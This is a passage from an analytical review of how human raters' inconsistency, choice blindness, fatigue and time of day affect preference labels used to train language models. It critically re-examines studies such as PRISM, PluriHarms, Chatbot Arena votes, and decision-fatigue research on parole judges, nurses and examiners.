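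They looked for people who had contradicted themselves in PRISM, where participants scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In 44 cases from PRISM, a person had given scores at least 15 points apart (out of 100) to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
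|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
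| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but has not made up their mind | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fix the task or screen raters where there are artefacts. They would train on genuine preferences, even unsettled ones.

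In the "Hello" example, the chatbot had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers could not think of any preference that would make this reply score 10 on one occasion and 100 on another. Such scores are poor training data. The person may have had no real preference, but they may also have slipped with the scale, lost interest, or compared the reply with a warmer greeting from another model. PRISM participants scored responses as part of whole conversations, so the same reply sometimes appeared in different circumstances.

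The 44 cases also cannot show how common non-attitudes are, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They selected the cases because the scores conflicted, so the 57% they classified as non-attitudes is a share of conflicts, not of all labels. The three scores for "Hello" form three conflicting pairs, so one person's reactions to one greeting may account for three of the 44 cases. The researchers also acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

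### How often people contradicted themselves

For a broader measure, the researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and again counted a difference of at least 15 points as a conflict. Raters gave conflicting scores in 19.9% of these pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673), though neither figure measures inconsistency alone.

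In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical responses. In the other 71, the person had scored two different responses to similar prompts, and raters are supposed to score different responses differently. An appendix table that uses the same similarity threshold gives a conflict rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%. There, the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. We would expect this if most of the differences came from the responses and not from raters changing their minds.

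The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% has a similar problem. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers relied on seven pairs of related prompts. They judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differed in substance and that one prompt in each deserved a higher harm rating. In 106 cases, raters scored that prompt more than 15 points higher. The paper's detailed analysis classifies these cases as consistent, but they make up 44% of the 240 conflicts counted in the 35.7% figure.

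The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each to be equivalent. In these pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. Nearly all of these large differences came from two pairs, one about nuclear reactors and one about software security. The equivalence was also one researcher's judgement, and the raters as a group did not share it for the reactor prompts. Their average harm rating was 79.6 for the prompt asking how to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 64.7 for the one asking how to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

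If individual raters' answers had varied only at random, the two averages should have been close, as they were for the security prompts (48.2 and 49.3). Either the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction, or the raters saw a real difference between the requests. A wording effect would be a problem for training, but raters could still have a stable view of each prompt.

The study mentioned earlier, in which removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of harm verdicts, measured inconsistency without repeating prompts. The researchers grouped each rater's prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in the rater's scores within a theme by the variation among random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 is supposed to suggest weak or absent preferences. But a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, and a careful rater who distinguishes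 sharply between them would also have a high ratio.

The group comparison adds to the doubt. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to combine these two counts, in which case removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering for consistency also selected stricter raters.

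Most raters in the same analysis did seem to have structured views, since on average their scores varied significantly less within themes than in random sets of prompts. There was no separate cluster of bad raters, and characteristics such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it with a background questionnaire.

### Objections to checking for real preferences

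One objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability. They reply that a single noise model would not separate the four categories, each of which needs its own remedy. This is a good reason to distinguish the categories if researchers can do so reliably. But Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

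Another objection is that inattention explains the contradictions, so clearer tasks and stricter quality control would solve the problem. The researchers reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and vary systematically with wording and content. The link with content is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it partly reflects the researchers' own rule. They classified all 18 conflicts about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide whether a preference was plausible.

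They are more cautious about how much this matters in practice. They argue that some of these errors are systematic and may not average out, but agree that nobody yet knows how common the problem is or how much it affects finished models. They also accept that human labels may matter less as developers use more automatic checks, but point out that human judgement is still important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

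They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. For a rater who gives the same label 80% of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

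An employer could also tie pay to these repeats. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses such a scheme and finds that self-agreement can be a better check on effort than comparison with an expert. The analysis assumes that committed raters are highly consistent, but attentive participants in the kidney experiments still changed some of their answers on hard choices. Paying for consistency could therefore penalise raters who are honestly unsure. It could also reward people for following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response, which would make their labels repeatable but systematically biased.

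### When raters explain a choice they did not make

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, partly to check that they are paying attention. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much such explanations reveal. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

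The 50 people said that something was wrong in only 18 of their 200 justifications, so 91% of the swaps went unreported. Thirty-nine people reported none of their four swaps. The result resembles those of earlier experiments on *choice blindness*, in which most people failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the photograph of a face they had just chosen.

In one example, participants compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. One person chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate.

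Wu used language models to classify what people wrote, then checked the classifications by hand:

| What the justification said | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| It matched the response the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| It matched the swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| It was too vague to match either one | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications that matched the swapped response are good evidence that people can give sensible reasons for a choice they did not make. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't prove that the recorded label is correct or that the rater chose for those reasons. The vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", would be even less useful for catching errors.

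Participants were not asked to repeat the same comparison, which Wu leaves to future work, so the result does not show that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. Someone can choose a response for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was, especially when the rejected one appears alone and the page states that they chose it. The 69 justifications that matched the original choice suggest that many people remembered something about their reasons, even though they did not report the swap.

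Some participants also noticed more than they reported. Overall, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people described them in a questionnaire afterwards without having objected at the time. They may have assumed the website had a fault, or not wanted to cause trouble. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close or hard to judge. People may more easily forget a choice they never felt strongly about.

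The 91% figure means that developers shouldn't rely on raters to notice when a tool displays or stores the wrong choice. Such a fault could also affect later labels, since in earlier research on faces, people given false feedback about their choices carried the altered preference into later ones. The figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because ordinary labelling tools do not swap responses, and the software in this experiment recorded each choice before the justification page appeared. Wu's experiment on training with altered labels is a separate matter.

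## Fatigue in the work logs of annotators

Repeated labels show how often raters change their answers, but not whether tiredness is the reason. A log of who gave each label, and when, is better evidence of the cause. If fatigue matters, labels should get worse late in a shift or after weeks of the same work, or raters should start giving the same answer many times in a row. The most detailed logs come from work on image questions and tweets, not from preference labels, and they conflict on how much raters' performance declines.

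### What else changes during a shift

Raters gain practice while they tire. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats each rater's first 25 tweets as a separate early phase, because people speed up at the start of a session. It excludes everything after the fiftieth tweet, partly because the data contained possible signs of fatigue. Accuracy could therefore stay flat over a session because gains from practice offset losses from fatigue.

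Difficult items may also make up a growing share of the work, because some platforms request extra labels for items that have already divided raters. Mixing in earlier items again can help separate this effect from a change in the rater. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study in which one rater labelled more items "annoying" on a later day, included 80 repeats. That rater changed 13 labels, two of them to "annoying" and none away from it. We would expect this direction if the rater's standard had shifted, but two changes are far too few to confirm it.

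Raters often choose when to stop, so the error rate in a log can change even if no one's accuracy does. Suppose half of the raters get 5% of items wrong and quit after an hour, while the other half get 10% wrong and stay for four hours. The logged error rate would rise from 7.5% in the first hour to 10% in the second. If the careful raters stayed longest, it would fall instead. Comparing raters only with their own earlier work solves this problem, unless they stop early on days when they feel tired. In that case, the long sessions come mostly from their good days.

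### A million answers about street scenes

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed just over a million answers that 94 raters gave over six days. The raters looked at small sections of photographs taken from cars and answered questions such as whether the object was on a bicycle. They chose their own hours and took 0.9 seconds per question on average.

The researchers had no answer key, so they counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority vote or if the rater chose "can't solve". By this measure, 4.2% of answers were errors. "Can't solve" made up 1.3% of all answers, or about three in ten errors.

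To estimate the effect of continuous work, they modelled the probability $p$ of an error as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u + v + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \text{controls}$$

Here $u$ stands for how ambiguous the image is, $v$ for how error-prone the rater is, and $t$ for the hours since the rater's last break of at least ten minutes. The controls cover the type of question and the day. The fitted odds ratios are 0.542 for $t$ and 1.212 for $t^2$, so after $t$ hours the odds of an error are the odds at the start of the session multiplied by

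$$0.542^{\,t} \times 1.212^{\,t^2}$$

This factor falls at first and reaches its lowest point at

$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.542}{2\ln 1.212} \approx 1.6 \text{ hours}$$

when the odds are about 0.61 times their starting value. They return to that value at 3.2 hours and are about 1.9 times as high after four. If a rater had a 4.2% chance of an error on some question at the start, the chance would be 2.6% at the lowest point and 7.6% after four hours.

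Liao and colleagues attribute the pattern to fatigue within shifts. The early fall in errors looks like practice or warming up, and fatigue is a natural explanation for the later rise. But the formula can't produce a curve that levels off, so the best fit could turn upwards at the end even if errors fell quickly and then stayed flat.

There is also less data for the later part of the curve. After the first 36 hours of the study, the median session lasted 41 minutes, so at least half the sessions ended while the fitted odds were still falling. At 0.9 seconds each, a million answers take about 260 hours, or less than three hours per rater over the six days. Some raters did far more than others, but four-hour sessions must have been uncommon.

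Much of the apparent rise in errors came from differences between raters and between images. In a simpler model that ignores these differences, the odds of an error after four hours are 7.6 times their starting value, compared with 1.9 times in the full model. The full model's adjustment may be incomplete. The platform collected between five and twelve answers per question and requested more when a question seemed ambiguous, so harder questions may have tended to come later. The model gives each image a single level of ambiguity for all six questions about it, but it can be easy to tell that an object is a person and hard to tell whether that person is on a bicycle.

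The timing of the curve depends on what counts as a break. Liao and colleagues refitted the simpler model with other definitions, and their odds ratios give these results:

| Break that ends a session | Lowest odds, relative to the start | Time of lowest odds | Back to starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.70 | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 0.55 | 1.3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 0.83 | 1.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
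| 60 minutes | 0.92 | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours |

The curve has the same general shape each time, but its low point moves by more than an hour, so 1.6 hours is not a reliable basis for scheduling breaks.

Time spent working continuously also did little to predict which answers would be errors. The researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Adding working time to the model raised this rate by 0.9 percentage points. Adding differences between raters raised it by a further 7.2 points, and adding differences between images instead raised it by 13.8.

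### The dataset where the curve disappears

The same researchers analysed 175,962 answers from 18 raters who decided whether an object was a pedestrian. In the full model, the odds ratios were 0.981 for time and 1.011 for time squared, and neither differed significantly from 1. Having less data does not alone explain this result, because the margin of error for the time-squared ratio extends only to about 1.06, well below the 1.212 in the first dataset.

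A simpler model of these answers showed errors rising with time, but the rise disappeared once the model accounted for differences between raters. We would expect this if the people who worked longest were the most error-prone from the start.

Every question in the second dataset received the same number of answers, so the platform was not collecting extra answers to the hard ones. This is consistent with the suspicion that the allocation of questions may have contributed to the curve in the first dataset. However, the second task was also more uniform, with a single question to which 94% of the answers were "yes", and it lasted only two days. Whatever the reason for the difference, a pattern that appears in only one of two similar image tasks is a poor basis for predicting when preference raters will tire.

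### A policy for cancelling answers

Liao and colleagues also designed a way to save money by cancelling some answers before raters give them. After 36 hours of ordinary work, a program starts estimating the chance that each rater will disagree with the majority on each question, and updates its estimates every hour. It cancels an answer if this chance is high and the question already has at least three answers with little dissent. If there are only three, they must all agree.

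In a simulation on the first dataset, the policy removed 35% of the answers and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Removing the same number of answers at random changed more of these labels. This result is not evidence about fatigue, because the policy does not take into account how long a rater has been working. The researchers left working time out because cancelling answers would change the length of raters' sessions in ways they could not determine from the existing log.

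The policy would also be riskier for preference labels. A rater who alone sees a bicycle in an image has probably made a mistake, but preferring the shorter of two condolence letters may be a matter of taste. The cuts were also uneven, with nine of the 87 raters losing more than half of their work. If those raters had shared an unusual view about what makes a good answer, much of that view would have disappeared from the data.

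### Ten weeks of Setswana tweets

Fatigue might also build up over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the exact time of every label in a project that ran from mid-March to late May. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they labelled seven batches of 500 tweets.

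Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop between the fourth and fifth. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one tweet in five, so two raters agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

The students also began to give the same label more times in a row. Their average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels during training and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches, with the clearest increase for two of the three. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot" labelling. However, the length of runs also depends on how common each label is. If a rater's labels come in no particular order, the average run is about

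$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of tweets that receive label $i$. Shares of 40%, 40% and 20% give an average run of 1.56, and shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 1.85. A student who became readier to call tweets neutral could therefore produce longer runs while reading every tweet with care. The researchers' measure makes no allowance for this.

The students' speed was not clearly linked to agreement. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. A project manager who watched only for rushing would have missed the decline in agreement.

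Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that harder tweets were not the main cause, because agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently software identified it as Setswana. These are weak measures of difficulty, because neither would detect indirect or ironic phrasing. The researchers blame such phrasing for most of the disagreements, which were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

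### Were the students working together?

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. A simpler explanation is that they were working together, and the number of tweets in each row supports this. If three people start a batch at the same moment and work separately, one who is 10% slower than the others will be a minute behind after ten minutes. Most of their tweets should then fall in the second row, but the first row has more than seven times as many tweets as the second.

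The students stayed within a minute of each other on hundreds of tweets, which suggests that they were keeping pace, perhaps in the same room or on a call. Their near-perfect agreement is also surprising for tweets that the researchers describe as truly ambiguous.

The paper states that the students worked independently and could not see one another's labels. The labelling software could hide the labels, but the students could still talk to one another, and the researchers did not test whether they had worked together. The researchers recommend shared online sessions to raise agreement. But if people agree more because they confer, three labels carry less information than three independent ones.

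A decrease in joint work could account for most of the decline in agreement. With this version of kappa, the value for a batch is the average across its tweets. If four fifths of the tweets in a batch were labelled by all the students within a minute and the rest more than a day apart, kappa would be 0.91. If all the tweets were labelled more than a day apart, it would be 0.65. Agreement could therefore have fallen from roughly the first batch's level to nearly the last batch's without the students becoming any less careful. The average gap between the first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh.

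A fairer test would compare early and late batches using only the tweets that the students labelled more than a day apart. If agreement still fell, fatigue or drifting standards would be more likely explanations. The researchers have released the timestamps, so others could run this test.

Even then, something other than labelling might have tired the students. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparations for the end of the semester.

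### Crowdworkers who barely changed

Much longer records show little decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Some raters described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The researchers followed people who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind.

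Between the start and end of the annotators' time on the job, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. Accuracy in checking rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, and the checkers became about 25% faster. Hata and colleagues conclude that long-term fatigue had no significant effect.

These results conflict less with the street-scene data than they seem to. Hata and colleagues measured time from each person's first task to their last, regardless of calendar dates, so their graphs could still be flat if everyone got worse each evening and recovered by morning. The size of the effect also depends on the scale used. The fall from 97.9% to 96.6% is only 1.3 percentage points, but the odds of an error became about 1.6 times as high.

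The people in the analysis were also free to leave, and those who found the work tiring may have left before their hundredth task. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who wrote descriptions completed 100 tasks. A separate experiment by the same researchers shows how people leaving can keep average quality high. They randomly assigned people to a checking task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on test questions, and showed some of them their current score. The stricter requirement did not significantly change how accurately people worked, but 200 of the 267 people who faced it and could see their scores stopped after falling below 96%.

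Raters can also put in less effort without a drop in their measured accuracy. About 7% of the long-term raters who wrote descriptions drifted towards generic phrases that fit almost any picture, and their descriptions still counted as correct because they were true. A preference rater who starts choosing the longer response to save effort would be just as hard to catch, because the longer response is often the better one.

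### What preference logs show so far

No published study seems to have used a large log of preference labels to test whether raters become less accurate or less consistent within a session. The closest is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

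Among votes on the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes from the same internet address, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of stricter visitors cannot explain all of the increase. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts.

Tired or bored voters might reject both answers to avoid choosing, but they should also become worse at telling good answers from bad. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner would then move towards 50%. In 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, this share stayed at about 66.5%. It had fallen during 2023, but the site then had far fewer votes on a small set of models. Chen and colleagues conclude that people came to expect more from chatbots as the technology improved. It is reassuring for training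 that choices between two answers held steady even as judgements of whether either was good enough changed.

The analysis compares votes by month, so it does not show how voting changes over a few hours. Votes from an address with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month, but those ten votes could have come from one evening or from many visits. Since the log records the time of each vote, researchers could apply the same method to single sessions. If the stronger model's share of votes moved towards 50% between a visitor's first and twentieth votes in a session, fading attention would be a likely explanation.

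Elapsed time can overstate how long an annotator spent working. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records how long each participant took to complete its opening survey, and the longest time, about six days, must have included time away from the survey.

Only one paper gives a direct figure for fatigue in preference labelling. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour when raters chose between two responses, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 with Du's own method, which uses sliders for support and opposition. The paper does not define "quality" or say how long the sessions lasted or how uncertain the figures are. Only five raters used each method, so one who tired easily could have produced the difference.

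*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) followed seven students who compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, over a week. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair and kept a fairly steady pace. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed their labels and two said "maybe". A steady pace is weak evidence that fatigue had no effect, because in the Setswana study agreement fell most after the students' speed had levelled off. Agreement among the story raters was also only slightly above chance, so a late fall would have been hard to see.

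### Two long answers and a one-second image

A rater who spends 0.9 seconds on each image question answers about 4,000 in an hour, while one who spends 5.2 minutes comparing each pair of stories completes about twelve. If fatigue depends on the number of items judged, as Beck and colleagues' analysis of hate speech labels in batches of 50 tweets tentatively suggested, preference raters should be able to work much longer before tiring. They also see more varied material and can reread a passage when their attention slips. But these advantages may help little if fatigue depends on hours of concentration.

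A tired rater can also read the first paragraph of each long response and skim the rest, whereas a one-second glance at a photograph leaves little to skip. Preference raters face more close decisions than the street-scene raters, who nearly always agreed, so a small loss of attention should change more preference labels.

Asking raters to compare responses offers some protection, because a rater who becomes harsher late in the day may still choose the same response. Arena voters similarly rejected more answers without changing which model they preferred. Comparison would not help a rater who has started to judge by appearance. Someone who gets tired of looking at street scenes and starts guessing will often disagree with the majority, so other raters can outvote them. Tired preference raters are more likely to share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer or better-formatted response, so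 they would confirm each other's mistakes.

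## Time of day, sleep and hunger

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference raters to different hours, or to have measured their sleep, hunger or stress and compared these with their labels. The distress hypothesis described earlier is also untested. The evidence comes from other kinds of judgement, made by parole judges, nurses, examiners and volunteers in sleep experiments. It shows fairly clearly that losing a night's sleep or working at a bad time of day weakens attention, but gives much less support for any change in what people prefer.

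Existing preference data rarely allow even a rough comparison of labels made at different hours. The raters who compared answers for *Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, worked whenever they were available. Each task had three or four raters, and a single rater judged most of the examples. If evening labels differed from morning labels, the cause could be the hour, the rater or the examples.

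The closest study of AI data by time of day concerns images. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate whether pictures looked real or altered, on a scale from −2 to +2, and grouped the raters by local start time. Average ratings were mostly steady from early morning to late night. The larger deviations came from the experiment in which alterations were hardest to spot, where average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by only 1.1 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 in the other five experiments.

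The time of day may matter more when a decision is close, which would be a problem for preference labels. But that experiment had 50 raters across five starting times, about ten in each group, so one or two unusual people could have shifted a group's average. Raters also chose their own starting times.

### The same people or different people

Labels can change over the day because the same people judge differently at different hours, or because different people are working. Suppose that, at every hour, students choose the friendlier of two responses 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. If students supply 10% of the morning's labels and 40% of the evening's, the friendlier response wins 52% of comparisons in the morning and 58% in the evening.

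*Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers* examined whether the people who answer surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk vary with time. The day of the week made very little difference, but time of day and serial position (whether someone took part early or late in the data collection) were associated with small demographic variations that the researchers considered important. A developer who posts one batch at breakfast and another at midnight may therefore be sampling two slightly different populations. The study concerns who takes part, so it doesn't show how much their preferences differ.

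Plots of accuracy by hour combine changes in each rater's accuracy with changes in who is working. Liao and colleagues' image raters chose their own hours, and the error rate plotted for each hour is an average over whoever was working then, so it can rise when a careful rater logs off.

Some studies have tried to keep the time of day from distorting their comparisons between methods, but their precautions don't show how it affects labels. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), which compared ways of labelling videos, ran all the methods at the same time, partly because full-time crowdworkers might mainly be available during business hours. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), an experiment on motivation in which people marked cells in images, adjusted for the time of day and the day of the week.

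The distinction also affects what a developer should do. If raters get worse late in the day, breaks or shorter shifts might help. If different people work in the evening, their preferences may be sincere, and it makes sense to release tasks throughout the day so that no single group dominates.

### The parole judges

The most famous claim that timing can change a verdict comes from a 2011 study of parole hearings in Israel. Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour was about 65% at the start of each session, fell to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making many decisions in a row wears judges down until they choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Because the judges both ate and rested during the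 breaks, the study could not separate the effects of hunger and tiredness.

The explanation assumes that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this assumption, as Vicario, Nitsche and colleagues (2025) recount in *Timing matters! Academic assessment changes throughout the day*. Prisoners without a lawyer usually had later appointments and were less likely to win parole than those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for legal representation. That answers the objection about lawyers, but late cases could still have been weaker in ways that nobody recorded.

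A simulation by Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem by showing that minimal planning around breaks would produce a fall in favourable rulings similar in size to the one in the data. Favourable rulings took roughly seven minutes and refusals five. A judge with six minutes left before lunch would hear the next case if it looked like a quick refusal, but would break early if it looked like a long one and hear it afterwards. The last ruling before lunch would then nearly always be a refusal, however fresh the judge felt.

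The simulation does not prove that the judges behaved like this, but it makes the steep fall poor evidence of their mental state. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the debate has been about whether the effect is as large as it looked. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

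Preference data could contain the same artefact if a labelling tool lets raters postpone items. A rater with three minutes left before a break might skip a pair of long technical answers and take a pair of short ones. Labels from the end of each session would then differ from earlier ones because the pairs were different.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Researchers have reported signs in several professions of decision fatigue, a decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many. Andersson and colleagues list studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and more opioids later in the day, surgeons recommended fewer operations as a session went on, and financial analysts rounded their forecasts more often. They object that researchers rarely use the theory to predict which way a decision should move. After seeing the results, researchers can describe both a refusal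 of parole and an extra prescription as the easy option.

The researchers tested the idea on calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where specialist nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The full dataset had 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The researchers developed their predictions using earlier data, and a journal accepted their plan before they had access to the new calls. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent.

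In the raw figures, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Fatigue could explain this rise, but the mix of callers also changes over the day. People with minor complaints may wait until morning, and ordinary clinics close in the evening.

To get round this, the study compared nurses whose shifts overlapped. On weekday afternoons, nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses starting an afternoon shift took calls from the same queue, more or less at random. On average, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. A separate test compared calls just before and after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, within busy stretches of work.

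| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Difference in urgency |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 7% higher | 0.07 points higher |
| Before a break against after it | 9% lower | 0.06 points lower |

The four tests used subsets of about 2,800 to 9,600 calls. Andersson and colleagues concluded that the data in each test were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

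That figure overstates the case against a small effect. It is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, and it depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis is taken to predict. If the estimate is $z$ standard errors from zero, the standard error is $s$, and the hypothesis expects effects with a typical size of $\tau$ in either direction, the factor in favour of an effect is approximately

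$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k}}\;\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{1+k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}$$

The researchers set $\tau$ to 10, although the urgency scale is only four points long. A hypothesis that predicts such large effects fits the data poorly whenever the real effect is small. For the shift comparison, the estimated difference in urgency was 0.071 points with a standard error of 0.038, so $z$ is about 1.9 and the formula gives 0.02, close to the published value. With a more plausible $\tau$ of 0.2 points, it gives 1.0. Counting only effects in the predicted direction roughly doubles this, to odds of about two to one in favour of fatigue, which is very weak evidence.

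The study is still strong evidence against a large effect. The top of the 95% interval for that comparison is about 0.15 points on the urgency scale, and nothing in the data resembles the fall from 65% to zero in the parole hearings. However, the nurses had software to guide their assessments, which may have protected them from such an effect, while preference raters usually have only written guidelines.

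The shift comparison cannot detect an effect of the time of day, because both groups of nurses were working at the same hours. If everyone's judgement got worse at 3 p.m., it would have done so in both groups.

### Examinations by the hour

Vicario and colleagues looked at the hour directly, using 104,552 oral examinations by 680 examiners at an Italian university between October 2018 and February 2020. The pass rate rose through the morning, peaked at noon and then fell:

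| Starting hour | Pass rate | Examinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 54.3% | 1,839 |
| 9 a.m. | 56.4% | 82,618 |
| 10 a.m. | 65.7% | 5,769 |
| 11 a.m. | 67.4% | 2,310 |
| Noon | 72.4% | 1,167 |
| 1 p.m. | 67.4% | 583 |
| 2 p.m. | 60.6% | 5,067 |
| 3 p.m. | 55.9% | 4,689 |
| 4 p.m. | 51.3% | 509 |

The 16-point gap between 9 a.m. and noon may not come from the examiners, though it would matter a great deal if it did. The records list 79% of the examinations as starting at 9 a.m. and only about 1% at noon. Examiners can't have heard that many students at nine, so the recorded time is probably often the start of the session, and many of the "9 a.m." students may have been examined at eleven. The few sessions that start at noon may also involve unusual courses or examiners. The researchers adjusted for the number of credits each course carried, but did not compare the same examiner or the same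 course at different hours.

Students also have daily rhythms, and the result of an oral examination depends on both the student and the examiner. Vicario and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether students gave better answers or examiners were more lenient. They also suggest both that tiredness could make examiners less strict later in the day and that it could make them more inclined to fail students. An explanation that allows for both outcomes is hard to test, a criticism that Andersson and colleagues made of the whole field.

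The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Andersson and colleagues also found a pattern over the day, but discounted it because the callers changed. Vicario and colleagues had no equivalent of the overlapping shifts, so they could not test their pattern with a similar comparison. The studies could also both be right if judgement varies with the time of day but does not worsen as work accumulates.

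Neither study recorded what anyone had eaten, so they provide little evidence about hunger. The pass rate was highest at noon, whereas we might expect it to be low just before lunch if hungry examiners were harsh. Vicario and colleagues mention earlier evidence that appetite can improve mental performance.

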